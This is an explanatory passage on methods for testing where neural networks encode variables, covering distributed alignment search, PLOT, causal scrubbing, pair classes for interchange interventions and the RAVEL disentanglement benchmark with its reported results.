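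On the equality task, the later paper *PLOT* reached 99.3% by copying a few individual neurons in networks of the same design, compared with 99.7% for DAS. The 2023 neuron baseline did worse, probably because it tried only adjacent neurons, while *PLOT* could combine any neurons from any layer. Neurons did worse than the other methods on harder tasks. In a network that adds two four-bit numbers, *PLOT*'s best neuron swaps averaged 79% for the carries, compared with 94% for principal components and 99% for DAS.

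### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

Standard DAS needs a separate run for each subspace size, which is expensive when vectors are long. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size something that training can learn. In their method, boundless DAS, each rotated coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1:

M_i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) · sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the learned boundaries of the variable's block of coordinates. The weight is near 1 between them and near 0 outside. During training, the edit mixes base and source according to these weights, so gradients can move the boundaries. The temperature β decreases as training goes on, which sharpens the edges. At evaluation, every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

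Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four causal models, searching over seven layers and the last part of the prompt:

| Variable in the causal model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
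|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | 90% | about 50% |
| That check, and a second for the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The two weaker models beat a random rotation by only 10 to 12 points, compared with 36 to 40 for the boundary checks, so their raw scores make them look better than they are. Where the search succeeded, a variable occupied only 5% to 10% of the vector.

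The learned rotation also worked in new settings. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% on that range and 95% on $2.51 to $5.51. The score was still 83% when the researchers put unrelated text before the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These results are better evidence than the original 86%, because a subspace that merely pushed the model towards "yes" should not work when the answer is "True".

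Both versions of DAS are still in use, although Alpaca is now an old model. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models track a person's pronouns.

### Narrowing the search with PLOT

Boundless DAS removes the search over sizes, but the researcher still has to try each location. In the May 2026 paper *PLOT*, a full DAS search on the multiple-choice task covered two variables, 26 layers and 10 subspace sizes. The search required training 520 rotations and took about eight and a half hours.

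The PLOT method first finds promising locations without any training. For each variable in the causal model, it records how swapping that variable changes the output over a set of pairs. It does the same for each candidate location in the network. A location that carries a variable should have effects similar to that variable's across the pairs.

PLOT matches the lists with optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one set of points to another with the smallest total penalty. Each variable starts with an equal share of mass, and the penalty for moving it to a location grows with the difference between the variable's effects and the location's. The locations that receive the most mass from a variable are the best candidates for it. Standard optimal transport requires every location to receive a fixed share, which is a problem when most are irrelevant. With 26 layers and two variables,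 it matched the position of the correct option to layer 6, where whole-vector swaps never passed. Relaxing the requirement led to layers 17 or 19, where 69% to 78% of swaps passed.

The researcher can then narrow the search to parts of the chosen layer, or train DAS only there:

| Method on the multiple-choice task | IIA on test pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT, neurons | 83.3% | 49 minutes |
| PLOT, principal components | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
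| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |

Cutting the time by a factor of 20 is worth a loss of about two points. The two-stage search may matter more than optimal transport. When *PLOT* replaced optimal transport with a direct measurement of each location's IIA, neuron swaps scored 85.3% in 24 minutes.

PLOT does not always copy the source's value exactly. It multiplies the projected difference by a strength, which it tunes together with the number of locations. Some of the settings tested push the state well past the source's value, so the swap inserts a value that the network did not produce on a real input.

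### Declaring the answers with Programmable Semantic Interventions

DAS also needs a correct counterfactual output for every training pair, so someone must write the causal model as a working program. Programmable Semantic Interventions, Muratore and Mathis's November 2026 method, replaces the program with two simpler inputs from the researcher, a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should yield.

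For the multiple-choice task, the list is the four option labels in order. The rule is that, after the swap, the network should answer with the base's label at the position it picked on the source. For example, if the base's labels are X, C, P and A, and the network picks the fourth option on the source, it should answer A after the swap.

The method gets its targets by running the unedited network on the source prompt and rescaling the probabilities of the four labels to sum to 1. It then learns a subspace with the same projected-difference edit as DAS, using a cross-entropy loss between these targets and the edited network's probabilities. Base and source prompts can be paired at random, and no one has to supply the right answers.

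With the same amount of training, the method's better versions scored 90% to 92% at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and DAS scored 92%, which is within the variation between runs. The method's advantage appears on questions that the network gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions, about 80% of which the network answered correctly, and then examined 111 test pairs in which it got the source question wrong. After the swap, the network gave its own answer from the source run in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. This makes sense because a swap transfers what the network computed, whether or not it was right.

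The method works best when the answers form a short list and the network gives one of them a clearly higher probability than the rest. On RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, the network often spread its probability widely, and the method did worse than DAS. Sometimes the researcher has to solve the task to write the list. For example, studying the carry in 47 + 28 requires listing 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry.

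Dropping the program loses less than it may seem to, since IIA uses only the program's outputs. Without the program, though, a high score supports only the claim that a subspace carries the position of the chosen option, and does not show how the network finds that position.

### Why the search needs held-out pairs

All these methods choose a part of the network because swapping it gives the predicted outputs, and researchers then report how often it does. A high score on the pairs used in the search may therefore show only that the search had enough freedom to fit them. For example, Alpaca's rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. In *PLOT*'s multiple-choice experiment, DAS had to choose up to 1,152 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space using only 200 training pairs.

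This freedom can raise IIA even in networks with random weights. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks for the equality task, IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. In an untrained model of Alpaca's size, Wu and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The alignments' IIA fell to 0% on the new price ranges, added text and changed answer words.

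The published scores for the original equality experiment came from training pairs, but this turned out to matter little. The search used 640,000 pairs to fit a small rotation, and *PLOT* later got 99.7% for DAS on held-out pairs. Scores from training pairs may be misleading when the model is large and the search uses only a few hundred pairs.

Choosing the best layer or subspace size is also part of the search, even though it involves no gradients. *PLOT* therefore uses three separate sets of pairs: one to fit the alignment, one to choose among settings and one to report the score. In the multiple-choice experiment, no two sets share a base question, because new pairs made from familiar inputs would not test whether the alignment works on new inputs.

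Testing on held-out pairs does not rule out a learned direction that changes the output by a route the network does not normally use, because such a direction may work just as reliably on new inputs. Replacing the rotation with a flexible non-linear map makes a high score even less informative, which is why Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps.

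## Pairs that change the variable and pairs that hold it fixed

A test on held-out pairs can still be too easy. Swapping the AND-first network's unused spare units doesn't change its output, but those units scored 75% because the causal model predicts no change from the base output on 48 of the 64 pairs. To interpret a score, we need to know on how many pairs the causal model predicts a changed output, and the network's accuracy on those pairs.

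### Three classes of pair

Every swap of a variable X belongs to one of three classes:

- In a sensitivity pair, X has different values on the base and the source, and the causal model predicts that the output will change.
- In an invariance pair, X has the same value on both, so the swap should change nothing, however much the two inputs differ otherwise.
- In a masked pair, X has different values, but the causal model predicts the same output as before because something else in the base makes X irrelevant.

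Here is one pair of each class from the running example, where X is p XOR q and the output is X AND r:

| Class | Base (p, q, r) | Source (p, q, r) | X on base | X on source | Output before the swap | Predicted output after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Invariance | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

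Whether a pair changes the variable or holds it fixed depends only on the causal model and the two inputs, so a researcher can sort the pairs before running the network. If the causal model has several variables, the researcher has to sort the pairs separately for each one, since a pair that changes one variable may leave another the same.

If an edit leaves the output unchanged on a sensitivity pair, either the edited part of the network does not carry X or nothing downstream uses the X it carries. Passing a sensitivity pair is weaker evidence when the task has only two possible outputs, because an edit that always flipped the answer would pass every sensitivity pair, though it would fail every invariance pair.

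Invariance pairs can show that a part carries more than X. For example, if the part also holds r, copying it from the source in the table's second row also copies r = 0, which changes the output from 1 to 0.

Masked pairs test where the influence of X goes. In the causal model, X reaches the output only through the AND with r, so when r is 0, changing X should have no effect. If the output changes anyway, the copied part affects it through a route that is not in the causal model.

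In language tasks, masked pairs usually come from prompts that ask about something else. Muratore and Mathis give the example of a city's continent. Changing it inside the network should change the answer to a question about the continent, but not the answer to a question about the city's language. Their method handles such cases with a gate, which is 1 if the prompt asks about the variable and 0 if it does not. When the gate is 1, the target comes from the source as usual, and when it is 0, the target is the base's own answer probabilities. (RAVEL, the benchmark from which the example comes, has a separate score for leaving other attributes alone.)

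*PLOT* sorts pairs into only two classes, by whether the variable's value changes. This works for its three tasks because none of them has masked pairs. In the equality task, changing either relation always flips the answer. In binary addition, changing a carry always changes a digit of the sum, and in the multiple-choice task, every option has a different letter. But in the running example, a two-way split would group the masked pairs with the sensitivity pairs, so a swap that did nothing would score 50% on the sensitivity test.

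### IIA as a weighted average

Since each pair belongs to exactly one class, we can split the sum in the formula for IIA into three parts:

IIA = w_S · A_S + w_I · A_I + w_M · A_M

A_S, A_I and A_M are the shares of sensitivity, invariance and masked pairs that the network passes. The weights w_S, w_I and w_M are the shares of all tested pairs that belong to each class, and they add up to 1.

The accuracies depend on the network and the alignment, while the weights depend on how the researcher chose the pairs. If 90% of the pairs are invariance pairs and the rest are sensitivity pairs, a swap that does nothing scores 90%. *PLOT* criticizes earlier studies for this reason, since they mixed the two classes and reported one figure. Readers cannot recover the three accuracies from a single figure, even if they know the weights.

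*PLOT* instead tests each class on its own pairs and, for the equality and addition tasks, gives the classes equal weight in the average. On the equality task, its neuron swaps passed 99.2% and 99.1% of the sensitivity pairs for the two relations, and 99.9% and 99.0% of the invariance pairs. DAS passed 99.4% and 99.3% of the sensitivity pairs and nearly 100% of the invariance pairs. The separate figures are much more informative than the averages (99.3% for the neuron swaps and 99.7% for DAS) because they rule out both a part that does nothing and a part that brings in a lot of other information.

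### All 64 pairs of the running example

X is 1 on four of the eight inputs and 0 on the other four, so it differs between base and source in 32 of the 64 ordered pairs. The base has r = 1 in 16 of these, which are the sensitivity pairs, and r = 0 in the other 16, which are masked. X is the same in the remaining 32 pairs, which are the invariance pairs and include the eight that pair an input with itself. The weights are therefore 1/4 for sensitivity pairs, 1/4 for masked pairs and 1/2 for invariance pairs.

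Suppose that the network answers all eight inputs correctly. Three wrong alignments then get the same IIA:

| What the swap copies | Sensitivity (16 pairs) | Invariance (32 pairs) | Masked (16 pairs) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| The whole state | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A part that holds p | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| The units a and b of the XOR-first network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

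If the swap has no effect, the network gives its usual answer to the base input. This answer matches the predicted output for every invariance and masked pair, but for no sensitivity pair. Swapping the spare units of the AND-first network produces this pattern.

A whole-state swap makes the network give its answer to the source s, which is X(s) AND r(s). The causal model predicts X(s) AND r(b), where b is the base. When X(s) is 0, both expressions are 0 and the swap passes. When X(s) is 1, the swap passes only if r has the same value on both inputs. In every class, X(s) is 0 in half of the pairs, and r matches in half of the others, so the pass rate is 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. Copying u and v together in the AND-first network gives the same result, since they completely determine its output.

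The input unit p of the XOR-first network is an example of a part that holds p. After the swap, the network computes (p(s) XOR q(b)) AND r(b), whereas the causal model predicts (p(s) XOR q(s)) AND r(b). The two outputs agree if r(b) is 0 or if q has the same value on both inputs. All masked pairs have r(b) = 0, so they all pass. In a sensitivity pair, exactly one of p and q differs between the inputs, so the swap passes in the 8 pairs where p differs and fails in the 8 where q differs. Of the 32 invariance pairs, 16 pass because r(b) is 0, and 8 of the other 16 pass because q matches.

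The three accuracies reveal different faults. If a part scores 0% on sensitivity pairs, there is no evidence that it does anything. The whole-state swap fails on invariance pairs and also on masked pairs, because it copies r along with X. The part that holds p passes all the masked pairs, so its influence goes through the AND with r, but it often carries the wrong value. Sorting the failed sensitivity pairs by which input bit changed would show that the missing information is q.

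In none of these cases are the masked pairs necessary to detect the error. To see when they are, add a second layer to the XOR-first network with two units:

- x = a + b, which equals X
- m = ReLU(a + b − c), which is 1 only when X is 1 and r is 0

Let the output be ReLU(x − m). The network still answers every input correctly. If we align X with the unit x alone, all the sensitivity and invariance pairs pass. But when the base has X = 0 and r = 0, m is 0, so copying x = 1 from a source makes the output 1, although the causal model predicts 0. 8 of the 16 masked pairs fail this way, so the IIA over all 64 pairs is 87.5%. Without the masked pairs, it would be 100%. The fault is in the alignment, because all 64 pairs still pass when we copy a and b from the first layer.

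### How to build the pairs

With eight inputs, we can run every pair. In larger tasks, a random sample of pairs may include hardly any sensitivity pairs. *PLOT*'s version of the equality task has 100 possible objects. If we drew four objects at random for each input, the two objects on the left would match 1% of the time. "Do the left objects match?" would have the same value for both inputs in about 98% of pairs, so an edit that did nothing would score about 98%. Researchers therefore usually start from a base and build sources that differ from it in chosen ways.

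The simplest way is to change one factor at a time and match the rest. The table below does this for the four inputs with r = 1 as bases, and shows how often each wrong alignment passes:

| What differs in the source | Class for X | No edit | Whole state | Part that holds p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p only | Sensitivity | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| q only | Sensitivity | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| p and q | Invariance | 100% | 100% | 0% |
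| r only | Invariance | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Matching the base and source inputs on everything but one variable makes failures easier to explain, but it also makes sensitivity pairs easier to pass. When only p differs, the predicted output is the source's own answer, so even swapping the whole state produces the right output. The pairs that change only r are therefore essential, because they are the only ones in the table that a whole-state swap fails.

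If a researcher always changes X by flipping p, and changes only r in the invariance pairs, the part of the network that holds p will get a perfect score in both classes even though it doesn't hold X. To detect this error, some sources must change X through q, or flip p and q together so that X stays the same.

A related problem arises when a source changes two variables of the causal model at once. *PLOT*'s multiple-choice experiment has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for its letter. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt states that a banana is yellow and asks what colour it is. The options are A red, B blue, C yellow and D green, so the answer is C, in third position. The paper builds three kinds of source from it:

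| Source | Options | Source's answer | Prediction if we copy the position | Prediction if we copy the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours reordered | A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B | B |
| New letters | H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | P | C | P |
| Both changes | H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | T | B | T |

Reordering the colours changes both the position and the letter of the answer. Copying either one predicts B, so a part that carries only the letter would pass as a carrier of the position. Changing the letters instead leaves the position the same, so this pair tests invariance for the position and sensitivity for the letter. Making both changes also separates the variables, because copying the position predicts B, the base's letter at the new position, while copying the letter predicts T, the source's letter.

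*PLOT* tests position on this task with 200 sensitivity pairs and no invariance pairs, so it leaves out sources that change only the letters. Sources that change both the position and the letters partly make up for this, since they can also expose a part that carries the letter. But they do not directly test whether the base's answer stays the same after a swap that should not change it, and an edit could fail that test while passing the sensitivity pairs.

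A pair can change several variables at once if copying each one alone should give a different output. In binary addition, for example, carries often change together. The sum 7 + 0 has no carries, while 7 + 1 has a carry out of each of the lowest three digits. With 7 + 0 as the base and 7 + 1 as the source, copying only the first carry should give 9, only the second 11, and only the third 15, so the output shows which carry the swap moved.

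*PLOT* pairs each base input in this task with 26 sources. Eight flip a single input digit, and 18 change a particular carry. It then sorts the pairs separately for each of the three internal carries. If flipping a digit leaves a carry unchanged, the pair is an invariance pair for that carry, and the source usually has a different sum.

It is hard to change only one thing in a text. Since at least 2020, researchers have run similar tests on inputs alone, editing one factor in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how these tests can mislead. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Much of the apparent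 sensitivity to gender may therefore be sensitivity to any change in wording.

Their remedy is to compare each edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of patient demographics and writing style this way, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. With the same comparison, they still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

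The same control makes sense for swaps, so invariance sources should differ from the base about as much as sensitivity sources do. If sensitivity sources are reworded heavily and invariance sources are nearly identical to the base, a location that reacts to wording in general could appear to carry the variable. Matching the sources matters most for yes-or-no tasks, where a general disturbance has a good chance of producing the predicted answer.

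### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses only swaps that should change nothing. It starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network carry which variables and how the variables depend on one another. Any part that the hypothesis leaves out is treated as unimportant. Under this hypothesis, a part that carries a variable can take its activations from any input on which the variable has the same value, and an unimportant part can take them from any input at all.

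The method makes as many of these replacements as possible at the same time:

1. Pick a random reference input.
2. Start at the network's output and find the parts that feed directly into it.
3. For each of these parts that carries a variable, pick a random input on which the variable has the same value as on the reference. Compute the part's activations by working backwards from it in the same way, with the newly picked input as the reference.
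4. For the unimportant parts that feed into the same place, pick one random input without restriction and take all their activations from it.
5. Compute the output from the activations collected in this way.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs, average the results, and compare the average with that of the unedited network.

Researchers usually average the network's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. Redwood Research rescales this average so that 100% means the loss of the unedited network and 0% means the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

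Such a method can detect an unused part, even though an edit with no effect passes every invariance pair, because it also replaces the parts assumed to be unimportant. Suppose the hypothesis is that the AND-first network's spare units carry X and that u and v are unimportant. Step 4 then takes u and v from a random input, so the network gives its answer to that input. The correct output is 1 on a quarter of the inputs, so this answer is right for the reference with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%. Shuffling the correct answers gives the same accuracy, so the hypothesis scores 0% on the rescaled measure if we use accuracy in place of loss.

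In some cases, causal scrubbing also covers the sensitivity pairs. One example is the XOR-first network with the hypothesis that a and b carry X and c carries r. If the reference is (0, 1, 1), X and r are both 1, and the correct output is 1. The method may take a and b from (1, 0, 0) and c from (1, 1, 1), which gives a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. An interchange intervention on the sensitivity pair with base (1, 1, 1) and source (1, 0, 0) produces the same state. The two methods therefore run the same test with the same expected output, although causal scrubbing takes that output from a real input and IIA takes it from the causal model.

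Causal scrubbing also finds the fault in the AND network that had an IIA of 81.25%. If the reference is (1, 1), there are two possible inputs for each of the two hidden units, which gives four combinations. Three of them make the network output False when it should output True.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The main claim was that three attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further claims described how the heads get this information:

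| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Main claim, with details for the first two heads | 88% |
| Main claim, with details for the third head | 84% |
| Main claim, with details for all three heads | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, and the test of the most detailed one combines activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The drop to 72% suggests that some of the details are wrong or incomplete.

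The second experiment examined induction in a two-layer language model. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after A when "A B" occurred earlier in the text. A simple account of how the attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the performance. Adding several paths to the account, including one that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%. This is strong evidence that the simple account left out a lot, which swapping one variable at a time might not have revealed.

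A high score can still be misleading. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important allows no replacements and scores 100% without explaining anything, so we have to consider how much a hypothesis claims as well as its score. Redwood Research also describes two ways in which leaving something out can raise the score:

- Some parts of a network may hold back a rule of thumb in cases where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these parts only do harm, so scrambling them can make up for a loss elsewhere.
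- If two parts have errors that go together, taking their activations from different inputs makes the errors partly cancel out.

The data can also limit the test. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot show which of them a part carries. For example, if q were 0 in every input, X would always equal p, and a part that holds p would pass the test for X. IIA would have the same problem with pairs from that dataset. Sometimes no other input shares the variable's value, so there is nothing to swap in. The method also does not allow swapping activations between inputs whose values are only approximately equal, which makes continuous quantities awkward to test. And because it follows every path from the output back to the input separately, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

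Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much. A large change means the original hypothesis left out something important.

It is also unclear how high a score should be. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. In a later review, he still considered the measure the most reasonable available, and said the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of its low scores.

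A reader asked Redwood Research whether the method could also include swaps that should change the network's behaviour. Redwood replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could put the network in states it never reaches on ordinary inputs. The network might then fail the test even if the hypothesis correctly describes how it handles ordinary inputs.

This objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. In the running example, every combination of X and r occurs in some input, so sensitivity pairs require nothing beyond what causal scrubbing already requires. The objection is stronger when a swap combines values that never occur together. For example, if r were always 0 when X was 1 in the dataset, copying X = 1 into a base with r = 1 would create a combination that the network had never had to handle. As with the AND network, a failure on that combination would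 matter mainly to someone who wants to predict the effects of edits.

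## RAVEL: separate scores for changing an attribute and leaving the others alone

A language model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" also has information about the city's country, language and location. If part of the network carries the continent, swapping in that part's activations from a prompt about another city should transfer that city's continent and leave the other attributes unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that scores these two requirements separately.

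Suppose we think a subspace encodes a city's continent. We run the model on the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city" and copy the activations in that subspace into its run on the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from Europe to Asia. We then make the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French, and if it becomes Japanese, the subspace encodes more than the continent. We need both prompts because an edit that does nothing would still give French, and an edit that turns Paris into Tokyo altogether would still give Asia.

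Huang and colleagues make the swap at the last token of the city's name. The language models they study process text from left to right, so the vector at that token cannot depend on the words after it. If two prompts begin with "Paris" and continue with different questions, the edit changes the same vector in the same way in both.

### Entities, prompts and splits

The benchmark covers five types of entity:

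| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Continent, country, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Past tense, singular form, definition, pronunciation |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, gender, country of birth, year of birth, year of the award |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Industry, duty, work location, gender bias |
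| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Colour, size, texture, biological category |

Every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. For example, the entry for Seattle in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* lists North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122 and the time zone America/Los_Angeles.

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but the answers to both are numbers from the same range.

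Some prompts are questions about an attribute, written either as an ordinary sentence or in JSON, a format with labelled fields. They may include worked examples, such as "Toronto is in Canada". Other prompts are Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity but contain no question about it. These can only be used as source prompts, because a base prompt needs a question.

RAVEL holds out test data in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing, with the same templates in all three groups. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three groups.

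The entity split better tests whether a subspace encodes an attribute in general. When Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on vectors from the language model Llama2-7B, the probes were at least 99% accurate on new prompts about entities from the training set. On new entities, accuracy fell to 78% for a city's country and 18% for its latitude. It was 0% for a verb's past tense, because a probe can only output values that were in its training data. The high accuracy on familiar entities is little evidence that the probes found a general encoding, since a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any assignment of values to a few hundred entities.

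The researchers also filter the data for each model, keeping the entities and templates that the model handles best. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, and the model's accuracy on the remaining prompts was 94% to 97%, depending on entity type. Latitudes and longitudes counted as correct if they were within two degrees.

### Cause, Isolate and Disentangle

The Cause score is the share of swaps that transfer the attribute when the prompt asks about it. The Isolate score is the share that leave the answer alone when the prompt asks about something else. The Disentangle score is their mean:

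Cause(A) = E[ 1[ N_{F←s}(b_A) = A(s) ] ]

Isolate(A) = (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ_{B ≠ A} E[ 1[ N_{F←s}(b_B) = B(b) ] ]

Disentangle(A) = ½ · ( Cause(A) + Isolate(A) )

- A is the attribute under test, F is the part of the network's state that supposedly carries it, and k is the number of attributes for this type of entity.
- b_A is a prompt that asks for attribute A of the base entity b, and b_B asks for another attribute B.
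- A(s) is the source entity's value of A, and B(b) is the base entity's value of B.
- N_{F←s}(b_A) is the network's answer to b_A after the swap.
- E is the average over test pairs.

An entity type's score is the mean Disentangle score of its attributes, and the overall score is the mean of the five types.

The Isolate score is an average over the other attributes, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. For cities, k is 6, so Isolate averages over five attributes. If swapping the language always changed the country too but never affected the other four, Isolate would be 80%.

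The causal model behind these scores has one variable for each attribute and another for the attribute the prompt asks about. The Cause score therefore uses mostly sensitivity pairs. The Isolate score uses mostly masked pairs, plus some invariance pairs in which the two entities share the value of the attribute under test.

We can measure both scores with the same two prompts. In an example from the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* page, the base prompt is about which country Tokyo is in and the source prompt mentions Vancouver. Swapping the part that supposedly carries the country should change the answer from Japan to Canada, while swapping the part for any other attribute should leave it as Japan.

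An edit with no effect passes a Cause test when the base and source have the same value for the attribute being changed. If the base is about Paris, the source is about Rome and the prompt asks for the continent, the correct answer is Europe with or without the swap. Huang and colleagues' labelling rule makes no exception for such pairs, so they count towards the Cause score. This matters most for attributes with few values, such as continent, which has six, and much less for country, which has 158.

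A later version of the test does seem to include such pairs. *MIB* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the multiple-choice task, reports a single IIA for RAVEL, and only half of its test pairs ask about the swapped attribute. Muratore and Mathis found that swapping a random subspace of Gemma-2-2B scores up to 62% for continent and 51% for country. We would expect the 62% if about a quarter of the pairs that ask for the continent had two cities on the same continent.

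### Multi-task DAS

Ordinary DAS trains only on pairs whose question is about the attribute under test. Its loss is low whenever the edited network answers "Asia" to the continent question, whatever else the swap changes. A subspace that carries everything about Tokyo would therefore do as well as one that carries only the continent. Extra information may even lower the loss, which would lead gradient descent to include it. For example, directions that carry the country can help produce the answer "Asia" because Japan is in Asia.

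Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, for prompts that ask about other attributes:

Loss(F) = − E[ log P_F( A(s) | b_A ) ] − (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ_{B ≠ A} E[ log P_F( B(b) | b_B ) ]

P_F(y | b_A) is the probability that the network answers y to the prompt b_A after the swap. The first term is the loss of ordinary DAS. The second is large when the swap makes the network less likely to give the base entity's other attributes, so training now discourages swapping directions that carry them. The researchers call this method multi-task DAS. They also trained a mask over neurons in the same way.

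In 2026, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B where interventions change a city's language but not its continent, country, coordinates or time zone.

### The 2024 results on Llama2-7B

For each method, Huang and colleagues tried the vector at the last token of the entity's name at every layer. These were the best Disentangle scores:

| What the swap copies | New entities | New prompts |
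|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurons chosen by a mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Neurons chosen by a multi-task mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The methods that train on swaps did best, and adding the second loss term helped both. The differences are smaller than they may seem, though, because an edit that does nothing already scores near 50%.

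The separate scores give a clearer picture of what multi-task training does. These are the results for new cities:

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolate | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Latitude | 63.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 91.4% |
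| Longitude | 56.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 93.1% |
| Time zone | 74.0% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 92.9% |
| Mean | 73.0% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 89.8% |

Ordinary DAS usually transferred the country, but the same swap changed the answers to most questions about other attributes. Multi-task training raised Isolate by 38 points on average and lowered Cause by 16. Which method is better depends on the purpose. Finding directions that carry only the country requires a high Isolate score, but a subspace that often fails to transfer the country is a poor basis for predicting the effects of edits.

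In some cases multi-task training improved isolation but reduced transfer too much. On new prompts about familiar cities, it raised the Disentangle score for language from 41% to 55%, but the swap transferred the language only 20% of the time, down from 54%. On new verbs, multi-task DAS had a mean Isolate score of 90% and a mean Cause score of 9%. Neither multi-task nor ordinary DAS found a subspace for the past tense alone. On new verbs, multi-task DAS had a Cause score of 1% for the past tense, so the swap almost never transferred it. Ordinary DAS transferred it 92% of the time but had an Isolate score of only 12%.

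Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the size of the swapped part from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions. Larger parts generally had higher Cause scores and lower Isolate scores, because copying more of Tokyo's vector also copies more of Tokyo's other attributes. Multi-task DAS balanced the two scores well with about 4% of the dimensions.

The scores also depend on the layer. For the country subspace from multi-task DAS, Cause was already fairly high at layer 8 of 32, but Isolate rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. In earlier layers, subspaces that worked for the training cities failed on new cities. So a poor result at one layer does not mean that the attributes are inseparable throughout the network.

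### Attributes that would not separate

Under ordinary DAS, swapping almost any city attribute also changed the continent and the time zone. For example, swapping the continent subspace changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training mostly prevented this and separated language from continent, but country and language still affected each other, as did latitude and longitude.

These attributes may be hard to separate because the model stores them together, rather than because of a fault in the method. Huang and colleagues point out that there may be no subspace with perfect scores on both tests, and that finding such a limit would itself reveal how the model organises its knowledge. In support of this view, the same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods. These methods have different training objectives, so a flaw in one objective is an unlikely explanation.

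However, all five methods used the same vectors at the last token of the name, and they could swap only neurons or linear subspaces. If the model stores the language at another token or represents it non-linearly, all five would fail.

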